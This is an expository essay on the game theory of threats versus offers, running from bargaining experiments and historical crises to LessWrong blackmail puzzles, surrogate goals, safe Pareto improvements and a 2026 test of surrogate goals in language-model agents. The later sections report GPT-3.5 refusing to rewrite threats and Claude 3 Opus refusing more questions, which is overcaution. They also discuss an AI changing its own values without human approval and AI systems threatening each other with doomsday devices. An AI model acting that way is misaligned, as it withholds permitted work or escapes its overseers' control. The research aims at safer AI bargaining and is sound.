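If Bob threatened to harm a random refuser instead of following the list, two neighbors who both refused would each lose 25 on average, less than the 40 he was demanding. Each neighbor should then refuse if she expects even one other to refuse. Even with the list, the neighbors could beat him by acting together. The woman at the top of the list would lose 50 by refusing, but she would come out ahead if the other nine gave her 6 each. A government with few policemen facing a large crowd has the same weakness.

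Threats also make bribes cheaper, as Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella showed in their 2006 paper *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead?"). Suppose that granting a favor would leave an official 20 worse off, counting the risk of prosecution and a bad conscience. A criminal group would have to pay her at least 20 for it. If the group can also threaten her with a loss of 15, a bribe of 5 is enough. Even with the bribe, she is 15 worse off than if nobody had approached her, so this is a plain threat by Steiner's inequalities. In the model, groups that can use violence cheaply corrupt more decisions, and able people stay out of public office because the threats make it less attractive.

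These advantages shrink when the proposer doesn't know what the target wants. Brekhov's *Rewards versus Sanctions in International Relations* (2021) compares the two methods for a government that wants to change another's behavior. An earlier version, *Economic Rewards versus Economic Sanctions in International Relations*, reports that sanctions are never worse than rewards for the government using them if it has complete information. If it doesn't, rewards can be better. Both methods tempt the target to bluff by doing more of what the other government dislikes. A target that expects a reward for stopping wants to look as if it would take a large reward to persuade, while one that expects sanctions wants to look too determined to be worth threatening.

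### Trucks, carrots and sticks

Laboratory experiments can show how people use a power to harm, since the experimenter decides who gets it. In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss asked pairs of women to run two imaginary trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. Each player earned 60 cents for a delivery, less a cent for every second it took. The shortest route for both ran along a one-lane road, where they met head-on unless they took turns. A longer road was always open, but using it lost money. In some pairs, Acme controlled a gate that could block Bolt's way, and in others each player had a gate.

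Over 20 deliveries, pairs without gates made an average joint profit of about $2.03. Pairs with one gate lost about $4.06, and pairs with two gates lost about $8.75. Bolt did worse with a gate of her own than when only Acme had one, losing about $4.69 instead of $2.87. In Nash's theory, by contrast, a target can only gain from the power to retaliate, because the players always reach an agreement and never carry out their threats. Deutsch and Krauss's players often failed to agree and used their gates.

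The money was imaginary, however, and when Philip Gallo had people play a similar game for real money in 1966, they cooperated much more. Players in the original experiment also had no way to pay each other, so it couldn't compare threats with offers. It showed that people may do worse when they can harm each other, at least if they can't sign a contract and have little at stake.

James Andreoni, William Harbaugh and Lise Vesterlund compared rewards and punishments in a 2003 experiment in which one player divided a sum of money with another. In one version, the second player could then spend her own money to raise the divider's payoff by five cents for each cent she spent. In another she could lower it at the same rate, in a third she could do either, and in a fourth she could do neither. The power to reward by itself had little effect on how much dividers gave. The power to punish had some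 effect, mainly by discouraging the most selfish divisions, and the two together had by far the largest effect. This fits the argument that an effective threat contains a promise, since a divider who can expect both punishment for selfishness and reward for generosity has more to gain by being generous.

The second player announced nothing, so she made threats and promises only in the sense that the divider could guess what she might do. Once he had chosen, she had no selfish reason to spend anything on punishing or rewarding him, yet many second players did. The models of Bob and his guns leave out this willingness to punish and reward at a loss.

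Punishment's advantage in that experiment may not hold generally. In 2011, Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined 187 results from experiments on cooperation and found that rewards and punishments had statistically equivalent effects. Most of these studies measured how much people contributed to a group, so they are weaker evidence about extortion, where the person with the power to punish wants something for himself.

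### The threats that history records

Governments' threats involve far higher stakes than the few dollars used in experiments, but the power to make them is not randomly assigned. Todd Sechser's 2011 dataset of compellent threats lists 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened another with military force to make it change its behavior. About 41 percent of the threats succeeded.

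This figure doesn't show how well threats work in general, because the most effective ones may never enter the record. Suppose 100 governments each have a neighbor that could easily punish them. Sixty do what the neighbor wants without being asked. The other 40 wait for an explicit threat, and ten of them then give in. A historian who counted threats would find a success rate of 25 percent, although the neighbors got their way in 70 cases out of 100. The figure can also be too high, because governments that expect a threat to fail may not make one.

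Deterrence is even harder to study because, when no attack follows a threat, the threat may have worked or the other side may never have meant to attack. Successful offers are easier to find because the side that made them had to deliver what it promised. Comparing recorded threats with recorded offers could therefore make offers look more effective than they are.

In *Modeling threats and promises* (2023), Zagare and Kilgour built a game of carrot-and-stick diplomacy, which combines threats with promises, and applied it to the Munich crisis of 1938. The proposer first decides whether to make a demand. If he does, the target complies or resists. If she complies, he can keep his promise or break it. If she resists, he can carry out his threat or back down.

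If both sides knew each other's preferences, they would never fight, because the proposer would not make a demand that he expected her to resist. Zagare and Kilgour therefore assumed that each is unsure about the other. The proposer may be "perfidious" and "determined", in which case he will break his promise and carry out his threat, or "honorable" and "reluctant", in which case he will keep his promise but back down if she resists. The target also has two possible types:

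- A circumspect and steadfast target prefers a bargain that both sides keep to a diplomatic victory, but would rather fight than be cheated.
- A disruptive and irresolute target would most like to make the proposer back down, but would rather be cheated than fight.

Suppose each type of target values the four possible results of a demand at 3, 2, 1 and 0, in her own order of preference. Let *q* be the probability she gives to the proposer being perfidious and determined. A steadfast target gets 3(1 − *q*) on average by complying and 2(1 − *q*) + *q* by resisting, so she complies if *q* is below one half. An irresolute target gets 2(1 − *q*) + *q* by complying and 3(1 − *q*) by resisting, so she complies if *q* is above one half. Evidence that the proposer is dangerous therefore makes an irresolute target comply, but it makes a steadfast one resist because she also concludes that he won't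 keep his word.

Zagare and Kilgour found ten equilibria under their assumptions. In five of them the proposer never makes a demand, and at least one of these five exists whatever the two sides initially believe. Uncertainty can therefore keep the peace, although it also makes war possible.

In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, and said it would be his last territorial claim. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed him and agreed. Hitler then raised his demands and insisted on occupying the territory at once. After Britain mobilized its navy and France and Czechoslovakia also mobilized, Hitler agreed to a conference, where he got the Sudetenland. In Zagare and Kilgour's interpretation, it made sense for Hitler to look dangerous while he thought Britain was irresolute, but he needed to look honorable once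 he found that it might be steadfast. Less than six months later, he took most of what was left of Czechoslovakia.

The game helps explain why Hitler changed his manner when he did, but it leaves out the most important step, in which he met resistance and tried again on different terms. In the game, the proposer makes one demand and the target gives one answer, after which play is nearly over. Zagare and Kilgour describe Hitler's second attempt as a move from one equilibrium to another. A model like this can fit many different histories, because it has ten equilibria and historians have to infer the players' beliefs partly from what they did.

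Their names for the outcomes also obscure the baseline. They call the result "Both Win" if the target complies and the proposer keeps his promise, yet they assume that the target would have preferred the status quo. By Steiner's inequalities, the target has received a threat, and the promised reward is only that the proposer will take no more than he demanded. The Czechs, whose territory he demanded, had no seat at the conference.

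### Paying someone else

*Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extortioner who threatens to give money away rather than to do something unpleasant. He tells his target that unless she pays him, he will reward another person for doing something that happens to be bad for her.

One of their examples is a game in which two players have no conflict of interest. Alice can take the part of the target, who chooses Top or Bottom, while Carol chooses Left or Right. In each cell Alice's payoff comes first:

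| | Carol plays Left | Carol plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Alice plays Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Playing Bottom is better for Alice whatever Carol does, and playing Right is better for Carol whatever Alice does, so they get 10 each. Bob then tells Alice that unless she pays him 2, he will give Carol 3 whenever Carol plays Left. If Alice refuses, Carol gets 11 from Left and 10 from Right, so she switches to Left and Alice gets 6. If Alice pays, Carol has no reason to switch and Alice gets 8, so Alice pays.

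Ramírez and colleagues give two conditions that the reward must meet for Carol's switch to be certain:

- It must exceed what Carol would lose by playing Left instead of Right, given the way Alice would respond to Left. This makes the new outcome an equilibrium.
- It must also exceed what she would lose by playing Left while Alice kept to her original choice. This stops the old outcome from being an equilibrium as well.

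Alice plays Bottom in either case, so both conditions require a reward of more than 10 − 8 = 2. Bob's demand must be less than Alice would lose from the switch, which is 10 − 6 = 4. If he meets all three limits, she pays him and he never has to hand over the reward. He must bind himself to hand it over if she refuses, because after a refusal he would rather keep his 3. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that contracts enforced automatically on a blockchain could bind him.

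The scheme can work even when Alice would receive the money. Suppose that Carol's payoffs after Top are 6 for Left and 4 for Right, with everything else as before. Bob now says, "Pay me 2, or I will give you 3 whenever you play Top." If Alice refuses, Top is worth 1 more to her than Bottom whatever Carol does, so she will play Top. Carol knows this and plays Left, so Alice gets 4 plus Bob's 3, for a total of 7. If Alice pays Bob the 2, she ends up with 8. She is better off paying Bob not to give her money because his gift would change what Carol expects her to do.

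Ramírez and colleagues calculate that 56.25 percent of two-player games with two actions each are open to the version in which Bob rewards Carol, and about 17 percent to the version in which he rewards Alice. These percentages are shares of the possible orderings of payoffs and don't measure how common such situations are in real life.

They call the extortion "non-coercive" because Bob uses a reward and no punishment, but his proposal leaves Alice worse off. In the original game she would have 10 if Bob had said nothing, and she gets 8 by paying and 6 by refusing. This is Steiner's pattern for a threat, *n* > *a* > *b*. It also fits the economists' definition, since Bob has lowered what she gets by refusing. A test based only on whether the proposer would reward or punish, and not on who would be better off, would classify his proposal as an offer.

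Ordinary business can have the same structure. A manufacturer might ask a shop to pay for exclusive rights to sell its shoes, and say that otherwise it will supply the shop across the road at a discount. If the manufacturer would lose money on the discount and proposes it only to frighten the first shop, this looks like Bob's scheme. If it would have supplied both shops anyway, it is selling a favor, even though each shop's payoffs can be the same in both cases.

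### A norm against giving in

Targets can change the bargain too. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, includes a model in which a country threatens to cut off trade with a rival unless it makes a concession. Let *L* be the political pressure that the target's government would face during the crisis, and *K* the pressure on the government making the threat. If they settle, the target concedes something worth *x*. Nash's solution maximizes

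(*L* − *x*)(*K* + *x*), which gives *x* = (*L* − *K*)/2.

Kranz then adds a social norm against yielding to coercion. Because of this norm, the public will put up with losing a share *α* of its normal supplies before it starts to blame its own government. If *Y* is normal use, *S* is what would still be available in a crisis and *E* is the pressure from lost exports,

*L* = (1 − *α*)*Y* − *S* + *E*,

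or zero if that is negative. Each good counts in proportion to how much people would mind a shortage of it.

If *Y* is 100, *S* is 60, *E* is 10 and *K* is 20, then without a norm *L* is 50 and the target concedes 15. If people will tolerate losing a tenth of their normal supplies (*α* = 0.1), *L* falls to 40 and the concession to 10. At 0.3, the two governments would face equal pressure and the rival would gain nothing from making the threat. The target could get the same protection by securing another 30 units of supply, for example by subsidizing domestic factories, so the norm could save a country a lot of money by substituting for those factories.

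The norm makes a breakdown in bargaining less painful for the target's government, but doesn't make the target refuse to bargain. The usual formula still determines the outcome. The rival must also know about the norm, since he decides whether to threaten by predicting what he will get.

Kranz takes normal trade as the baseline, which is reasonable for countries that have built their industries around it. But the threatened act is a refusal to trade, and a country that announces higher prices for next year is also threatening not to sell at the old ones. The public has to decide which of these is coercion before the norm can work. If people put up with shortages every time a foreign supplier drove a hard bargain, they would protect their government from extortion but lose much useful trade.

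## Refusing threats and deflecting them, 2010 to 2026

Around 2010, people discussing decision theory on the internet forum LessWrong began looking for a way to recognize coercion from the proposer's motives. They suggested that Bob is threatening Alice if, knowing she would never respond, he would have no reason to do what he says he will do.

### The Baron and the Countess

The discussion grew out of a model by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Stuart Armstrong described in *The Blackmail Equation* in 2010. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 if it became public. The Baron wants 10 from her. He can keep quiet whatever she does, tell everyone whatever she does, tell only if she pays, or tell only if she doesn't. If she treats his plan as fixed and chooses her best response, the four plans bring him 0, −100, 0 and 10, so he chooses the last, which is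 blackmail.

Now suppose that he takes her plan as fixed, and that she plans never to pay. The same four plans bring him 0, −100, 0 and −100, so he keeps quiet. Each would like to be the one whose plan is taken as fixed, but Armstrong pointed out that they can't both be.

Some readers thought, like Schelling, that whoever commits first wins. Others thought the Countess needs no advance commitment, because whenever she wishes she had committed to refusing, she can just refuse. If the Baron can predict this, perhaps because both are computer programs and he has read her code, he will see that blackmail is pointless. This policy protects her only from someone who predicts her accurately and hasn't already committed himself.

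One commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Another replied that nobody could yet design a decision procedure that reliably did so. A third noted that the philosopher Derek Parfit had discussed similar ideas in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit favored keeping promises and ignoring threats among people who can see one another's motives. A threat here is a declaration that one will do something bad for both sides.

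*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) asks how anyone could tell blackmail from trade by the payoffs alone, and suggests that "blackmail" may just be what people call their own reluctance to cooperate. A commenter proposed using as a baseline what a player would do if he did not think the other player responded to incentives. In *semi open thread blackmail*, a 2013 discussion that Armstrong opened to collect examples, another commenter applied the same idea to a carmaker who has agreed to build a car for £100 under a contract that leaves out the color. Black paint costs £1 and green paint £150. The carmaker announces that he will paint the car green, which the buyer dislikes, unless she pays another £10. The commenter called this blackmail because the carmaker would have no motive to use green paint if the buyer were a rock, which cannot respond to incentives.

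### The non-response test

Suppose Bob knows that Alice will never pay him, whatever he says or does. He then does what is best for himself, and *n* is what she gets as a result. As in Nozick's test, *b* is what she gets by refusing the proposal he actually makes. The proposal is a threat if *b* < *n* and an offer if *b* is at least *n*.

The original Bob Rests when he has no hope of payment, so *n* is 0. His demand for 40 is a threat because refusing it leaves Alice at −50, which is below *n*. His proposal to Help for 20 is an offer because refusing it leaves her at 0, which equals *n*.

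The test identifies the proposals that a reputation for refusing would prevent. If Bob knows that Alice never gives in to demands like the first, he Rests, and she gets 0 instead of −40. If he knows that she never buys help, he also Rests, but she gets 0 instead of 10.

It also improves on a baseline that predicts the future from the past. When Bob Harms Alice every day until she pays, her status quo is −50, but he would stop if he knew she would never pay, so *n* is still 0 and he is still threatening her. When he raises his usual price for Help from 18 to 29, she gets less than she expected, but he would never have helped someone who didn't pay, so he is only driving a hard bargain. Nozick's slave owner is making a threat if he beats the slave to make the slave work, but an offer if he does it from cruelty and would beat a slave who never responded.

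The cruel slave owner shows the cost of the test, and Bob needs to change very little to become like him. Suppose Harm brings him 11 instead of 8:

| Bob's payoff from Harm | What he does if Alice never pays | Baseline *n* | Alice refuses to pay 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Rest | 0 | −50 | Threat |
| 11 | Harm | −50 | −50 | Offer |

In the second case he is selling a promise not to do something he wants to do. A reputation for refusing would now hurt Alice, since it would leave her at −50 instead of −40. So she still does well to follow the test, although it classifies a robber as a trader.

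A commenter in the 2013 discussion accepted this consequence. In that example, a man has his own reasons to divert a river, and diverting it will expose someone's compromising letters. He offers to leave the river alone for a fee. The commenter called the fee a fair split of the gains from trade but admitted that most people would feel it was extortion. Another commenter imagined a Baron who could sell the Countess's letters to a newspaper for $100,000 but offers them to her for $50,000. This commenter thought that ordinary speakers would still call the offer blackmail, but that the Countess should treat the Baron differently from a man who would have to pay to get the letters published.

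Alice may find it hard to tell whether Bob's payoff is 8 or 11, and Bob has reason to mislead her. He might even make himself enjoy harming people so that his threats pass as offers. The commenter who proposed the baseline in 2010 saw this problem and suggested applying the same reasoning one step earlier. If Bob had known that Alice would never respond, he would have had no reason to acquire a taste for harm, so his demand is a threat. But if he was born with that taste, his demand is an offer. Alice therefore can't classify the demand from Bob's payoffs alone, and has to know how he came to have them.

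### When refusing looks like a threat

The test also assumes that we know what an unresponsive person does. In the robbery, it seems obvious that she keeps her money. In Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each can Dare or Swerve, nothing is obvious. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, which list Alice's first here:

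| | Bob Dares | Bob Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Alice Swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Suppose Bob announces that he will Dare. Whether this is a threat depends on what we assume Alice does when she doesn't respond to him. If she always Swerves, he would Dare anyway, because that gets him 5 instead of 3, so he is only telling her the truth. If she always Dares, he would Swerve to avoid the crash, so his announcement is a threat. The same reasoning applies to Alice's announcement that she will Dare.

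The ultimatum game has a similar problem. Bob proposes how to divide 10, and Alice accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. She announces that she will reject anything below 5. The test counts this as a threat because it commits her to an act she would not choose if her announcement had no effect on Bob's offer. If he were certain to offer her 3 whatever she said, she would do better to take it.

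Even refusing to pay a robber counts as a threat under this definition. Suppose Bob were certain to threaten Alice whatever her policy was. She would then do best to pay him 40, leaving him with 50. Her policy of refusal counts as a threat because it leaves him with less than that, only 8, if he makes his threat and carries it out.

One possible reply is that Alice's policy leaves Bob with 10 if he makes no demand, the same as if they had never met, while his demand leaves her with less than she would have if they had never met, whether she pays or not. This seems right for the robbery, but it can't settle the ultimatum game. Neither player would have anything without the other, so the outcome in which they never meet doesn't determine how they should divide the 10.

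### Accepting unfair terms some of the time

Yudkowsky's answer was to accept an unfair proposal only with a probability low enough to make it unprofitable. Alice first decides what a fair outcome would give Bob. Call this *F*. Let *K* be what he gets if she accepts his actual terms and *d* what he gets if she refuses. If she accepts with probability *q*, unfairness doesn't pay when

*qK* + (1 − *q*)*d* < *F*, which means *q* < (*F* − *d*)/(*K* − *d*).

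| Bob's proposal | *F* | *K* | *d* | Alice accepts with probability below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 6 of the 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Keep 9 of the 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5/9, or 56% |
| Dare in Chicken | 3 | 5 | −9 | 6/7, or 86% |
| Help for 29 instead of 18 | 22 | 33 | 10 | 12/23, or 52% |
| Pay 40 or I Harm | 10 | 50 | 8 | 1/21, or 5% |

Refusing every unfair split would waste many deals between people who disagree slightly about what is fair. If Bob honestly believes that he deserves 5.5 of the 10, Alice can accept his terms about nine times in ten. He then averages a little under 5, so he gains nothing by holding his view, and they lose only one deal in ten. In Chicken, if Bob has torn out his steering wheel, Alice can Swerve 85 percent of the time. She then averages −0.5, which is much better than the −9 she would get by always crashing.

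When the threatener would lose little by carrying out a threat, the rule is to refuse almost every time. A commenter in the 2013 discussion had suggested the same approach to blackmail, with a formula based on the size of the demand and the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat. If Bob demands 40 and would lose 2 by carrying out his threat, Alice would refuse just over 19 times in 20 under this formula. That is slightly too low, because Bob would still gain about 0.1 on average. She has to refuse more than 20 times in 21 to make the threat unprofitable.

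The rule limits the damage from the symmetry problem but doesn't solve it, because the players still need a way to choose *F*. Two players who each think they deserve 7 of the 10 will each see the other as unfair, and many of their deals will fail. The rule also can't deter the Bob who gets 11 from Harm. If a fair outcome is for him to Rest and have 10, he does better than that when Alice refuses, so no value of *q* is low enough to deter him. The ROSE value of 2022 is one attempt to work out a fair division without rewarding the power to harm.

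### Boundaries as a baseline

The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed in 2022 that the disagreement point should depend on the boundaries between agents, such as skin, the walls of a house, and the borders of a country. Under his proposal, each party stays on their own side if they fail to agree.

Critch's proposal gives the answer most people want for Bob and Alice. Harm crosses Alice's boundary and Rest does not, so her baseline is 0 whether Harm brings Bob 8 or 11. Her baseline is still 0 if Bob enjoys helping and asks to be paid for it, because staying away from her does not cross her boundary. For the original Bob, Nash's formula then gives the honest price of 18 for Help. In effect, the proposal restores the consent condition of Nash's 1950 theory.

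Boundaries are clearest for bodies and fenced land. Noise and smoke cross everyone's boundaries all the time, and a man who diverts a river on his own land may flood his neighbor's land without entering it. Someone therefore has to decide which crossings count. If that depends on what each person has a right to, the proposal becomes a version of the moral baseline, although outsiders can at least observe a physical or informational barrier.

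Other disagreement points avoid the question of rights but have their own faults. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, needed one for agents who cooperate but can't communicate, and so can't make explicit threats. He considered a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone does what is best for themselves given what the others do, and the point that players reach by choosing threats in Nash's 1953 model. Treutlein showed that the threat point can leave a player worse off after bargaining than in an equilibrium without it. In one example, Alice ends with −12 instead of 0. But the Nash equilibrium can fail as a disagreement point when there are more than two players. If two of them cooperate in a way that hurts a third, there may be no agreement that every group would accept and that leaves everyone at least as well off as in the equilibrium.

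### Giving Bob something else to threaten

Even if nobody can agree on which demands to refuse, it may be possible to make failed threats less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, traces this idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld in its overview *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

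In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of Alice, who values her life and faces death threats. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. He still gets what he wants if she gives in, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her.

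Suppose the original Bob demands 40 from Alice, and she gives in four times in five. By her original values, she averages

0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−50) = −42.

If Bob threatens to make a sphere that also costs him 2, and she gives in just as often, she averages −32. He averages 41.6 either way, so he has no reason to object. If making the sphere costs him slightly less than Harm, he has a reason to prefer the sphere. The surrogate goal protects her only when a threat fails, so she still pays 40 whenever she gives in.

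Baumann described several conditions for this to work. The sphere should be something that never turns up naturally, so that Alice doesn't waste time looking for spheres. It has to be separate from what she already values, because if she chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, Bob could attack both goals with one death threat. Her dislike should grow with the size of the sphere, so that if Bob wants to raise the stakes, he makes a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Bob also has to believe that she has changed. But once she really hates spheres, she has every reason to hide it, so it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

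The new goal should also leave threats about as attractive as they were. If making spheres is legal and killing is not, Alice may receive more threats than before. If spheres are too expensive, Bob may punish her for the change by targeting what she originally cared about. Yudkowsky also objected that an Alice who hates spheres has the same reason to protect herself as before, so she might adopt a third goal to draw threats away from the second. Baumann thought she could prevent this by also caring about keeping her new goals.

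In principle, a surrogate goal could work without anyone defining a threat, as long as Alice dislikes all spheres. A safer version makes her care about a sphere only if someone makes it to threaten her. But then she has to recognize threats and distinguish them from trade, which Baumann called "quite difficult".

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Such a change is usually hard to find when people don't know how a game would end. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can let two people play Chicken or give each of them $5. Which is better for them depends on how they would play Chicken, and they can't easily settle that themselves. With the payoffs above,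 a coin toss to decide who Swerves gives each player an average of 3, but if each expects the other to give way, each expects 5 and rejects the coin toss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagined people who hand the game over to representatives, without knowing how the representatives will play. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome the representatives would reach in a game *G*. A different game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if it is certain that

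*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*))

for every player's payoff *u*, with at least one possible outcome strictly better for someone. To show this without predicting Π, they made two assumptions. Representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and they play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) expresses the second assumption as a correspondence that matches each outcome of one game with an outcome of the other.

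Two games have "the same structure" if their actions match up and each player's payoff in one game is *ax* + *b*, where *x* is that player's payoff in the other and *a* is positive. This property made Bob's robbery look like his sale, but here it is useful because it lets people replace a dangerous game with a milder one and expect the same play.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this works in Chicken. They give Bob a third action, Concede, which brings Alice 8 and Bob 0 whatever she does. He would never choose it on his own, because Swerving always gives him more. Before playing, the two sign a contract. Each will write "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they then do will depend on the papers:

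| | Bob writes "Dare" | Bob writes "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes "Dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Alice writes "Swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *x* from the original game has become 0.5*x* + 2.5, so no payoff is lower than before. The new game has the same structure, and whoever would have won the original still wins. If Alice writes "Dare" and Bob writes "Swerve", he Concedes and she pays him 3 of her 8. If both write "Dare", they draw lots and actually crash with probability 5/12. They can't agree to abolish the crash, because the result of both writing "Dare" has to stay bad enough, relative to the other outcomes, for them to bargain as they would have in the original game.

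Contracts can produce the same effect in other ways. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a form of renegotiation in which two programs first make their usual demands, and look for something better for both only if those demands are incompatible. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's current research agenda, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then they fight without the device.

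### Would people bargain as before?

Vojtěch Kovařík's main objection is that these schemes assume people will bargain as if the schemes didn't exist. Suppose Alice has an agent with a surrogate goal, and Bob now threatens it with a sphere. By her own values, she loses 40 when the agent pays and nothing when it refuses, so she would like to replace it with one that never pays. If Bob foresees this, he will ignore the sphere and threaten Harm.

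The change can happen without anyone planning it. If many people use such agents and copy whichever ones do best, tougher agents will spread because toughness has become less risky. Kovařík also noted that the parties may disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt, that someone may turn one down to look tough, and that companies could use these improvements to avoid competition that benefits their customers. Kovařík thought that the idea would work in some settings and fail in others, and that nobody can tell which by looking at a threat in isolation.

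One defense is for Alice to give her agent the surrogate goal first and leave every later decision about threats to the agent, so that whoever decides how tough to be really does dislike spheres. This works only if she doesn't interfere afterwards and Bob can see that she won't.

### Trying it on language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can respond to a harmless threat as they would to a real one. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning their own money. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with three versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumors about him if he refuses. In the surrogate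 version, it threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumors would have cost it. The third version is a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples in which it responded to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
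- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model never knew at the last step that the original threat was harmless.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

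For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They squared the difference and averaged it across scenarios. They also had to correct for chance, because a model that gives in half the time can easily do so 8 times in one set of 20 and 12 times in another, which would look like a change of 20 percentage points.

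Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, followed closely by the three-step procedure. These two methods also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. The simple prompt matched the original behavior much less well. One set of results is weak because GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. An agent with a badly designed surrogate goal might, for example, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 percent when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 percent when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about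 9 percent. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores showed no such drop.

These models are now old, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions better. A more lasting limitation is that the experiment made threats easy to recognize. Hardly anyone burns their own money except to influence someone, so a threat to do so easily passes the non-response test. In the detection step, the model only had to judge whether the text contained a coercive threat and whether the person making it would burn their own banknotes. It didn't have to distinguish extortion from a hard bargain.

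The preparations for the experiment suggest that this would have been harder. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore added instructions with examples of threats worth giving in to. In one example, an employee says he will resign and join a competitor unless he gets a raise. If he would leave anyway at his present salary, this is an offer to stay under the non-response test, but the models had to treat it as a threat.

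The experiment also tested only the target's side of the interaction. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with a surrogate goal, which would show whether the goal makes extortion more profitable. They also point out that real targets can do more than pay or refuse. A restaurant owner can answer false rumors with advertising, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

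### What the current agenda leaves open

The Center on Long-Term Risk now defines a safe Pareto improvement more generally, as any change to the parties' bargaining strategies that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. It also no longer requires an agent to have a new goal; it is enough for the agent to be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one.

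The definition guarantees that everyone gains if everyone takes part and keeps their original strategy, but not that each party will want to take part. The 2024 work on renegotiation proves that they will under certain assumptions, including that the parties choose their strategies independently and that they don't expect tougher demands from those who opt out. The agenda treats both assumptions as open to question. It also leaves open whether the parties need to verify, as the proof requires, what the others would have done in circumstances that never arose.

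The agenda restates Kovařík's objection as a choice between two conditions. Under the first, an agent demands the same whether or not the other side takes part. Under the second, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60 percent from everyone because it expects most conflicts to be harmless, when it would otherwise have demanded 50 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled which condition people should insist on. If they need the second, an AI developer may have to introduce a surrogate goal before making any other decision about how its system bargains.

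Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. A company might, as a precaution, forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then cut the AI off from everyone who could approve the change, it could not adopt a surrogate goal when it most needed one. The agenda suggests an exception for such cases, but the AI could misuse it.

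## Bargaining rules that give no reward for the power to harm, 2013 to 2022

Alice can refuse threats only if she can recognize them, and surrogate goals only make failed threats less harmful. Another approach is to change the formula for dividing the gains so that Bob gets nothing extra for being able to harm her. Alice then doesn't have to decide whether he has threatened her. In 2022 a LessWrong author who writes as Diffractor proposed such a formula, the ROSE value. It began as a repair to the CoCo value, the short form of Nash's 1953 theory of variable threats.

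### One game to play and one to imagine

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, observed that the solutions of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten all coincide when two players know each other's payoffs and can pay one another. They also found a simple way to calculate the common answer. If *A* is Alice's payoff and *B* is Bob's, then

*B* = (*A* + *B*)/2 + (*B* − *A*)/2.

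The first part is the average of the two payoffs. In a game where both players received this average, they would agree about everything. The second part is half of Bob's lead over Alice, and in a game played for this amount, whatever he won she would lose. Every two-player game is the sum of a cooperative game and a competitive game of this sort:

| Bob's action | Each player's payoff in the cooperative game | Bob's payoff in the competitive game | Alice's payoff in the competitive game |
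|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 5 | 5 | −5 |
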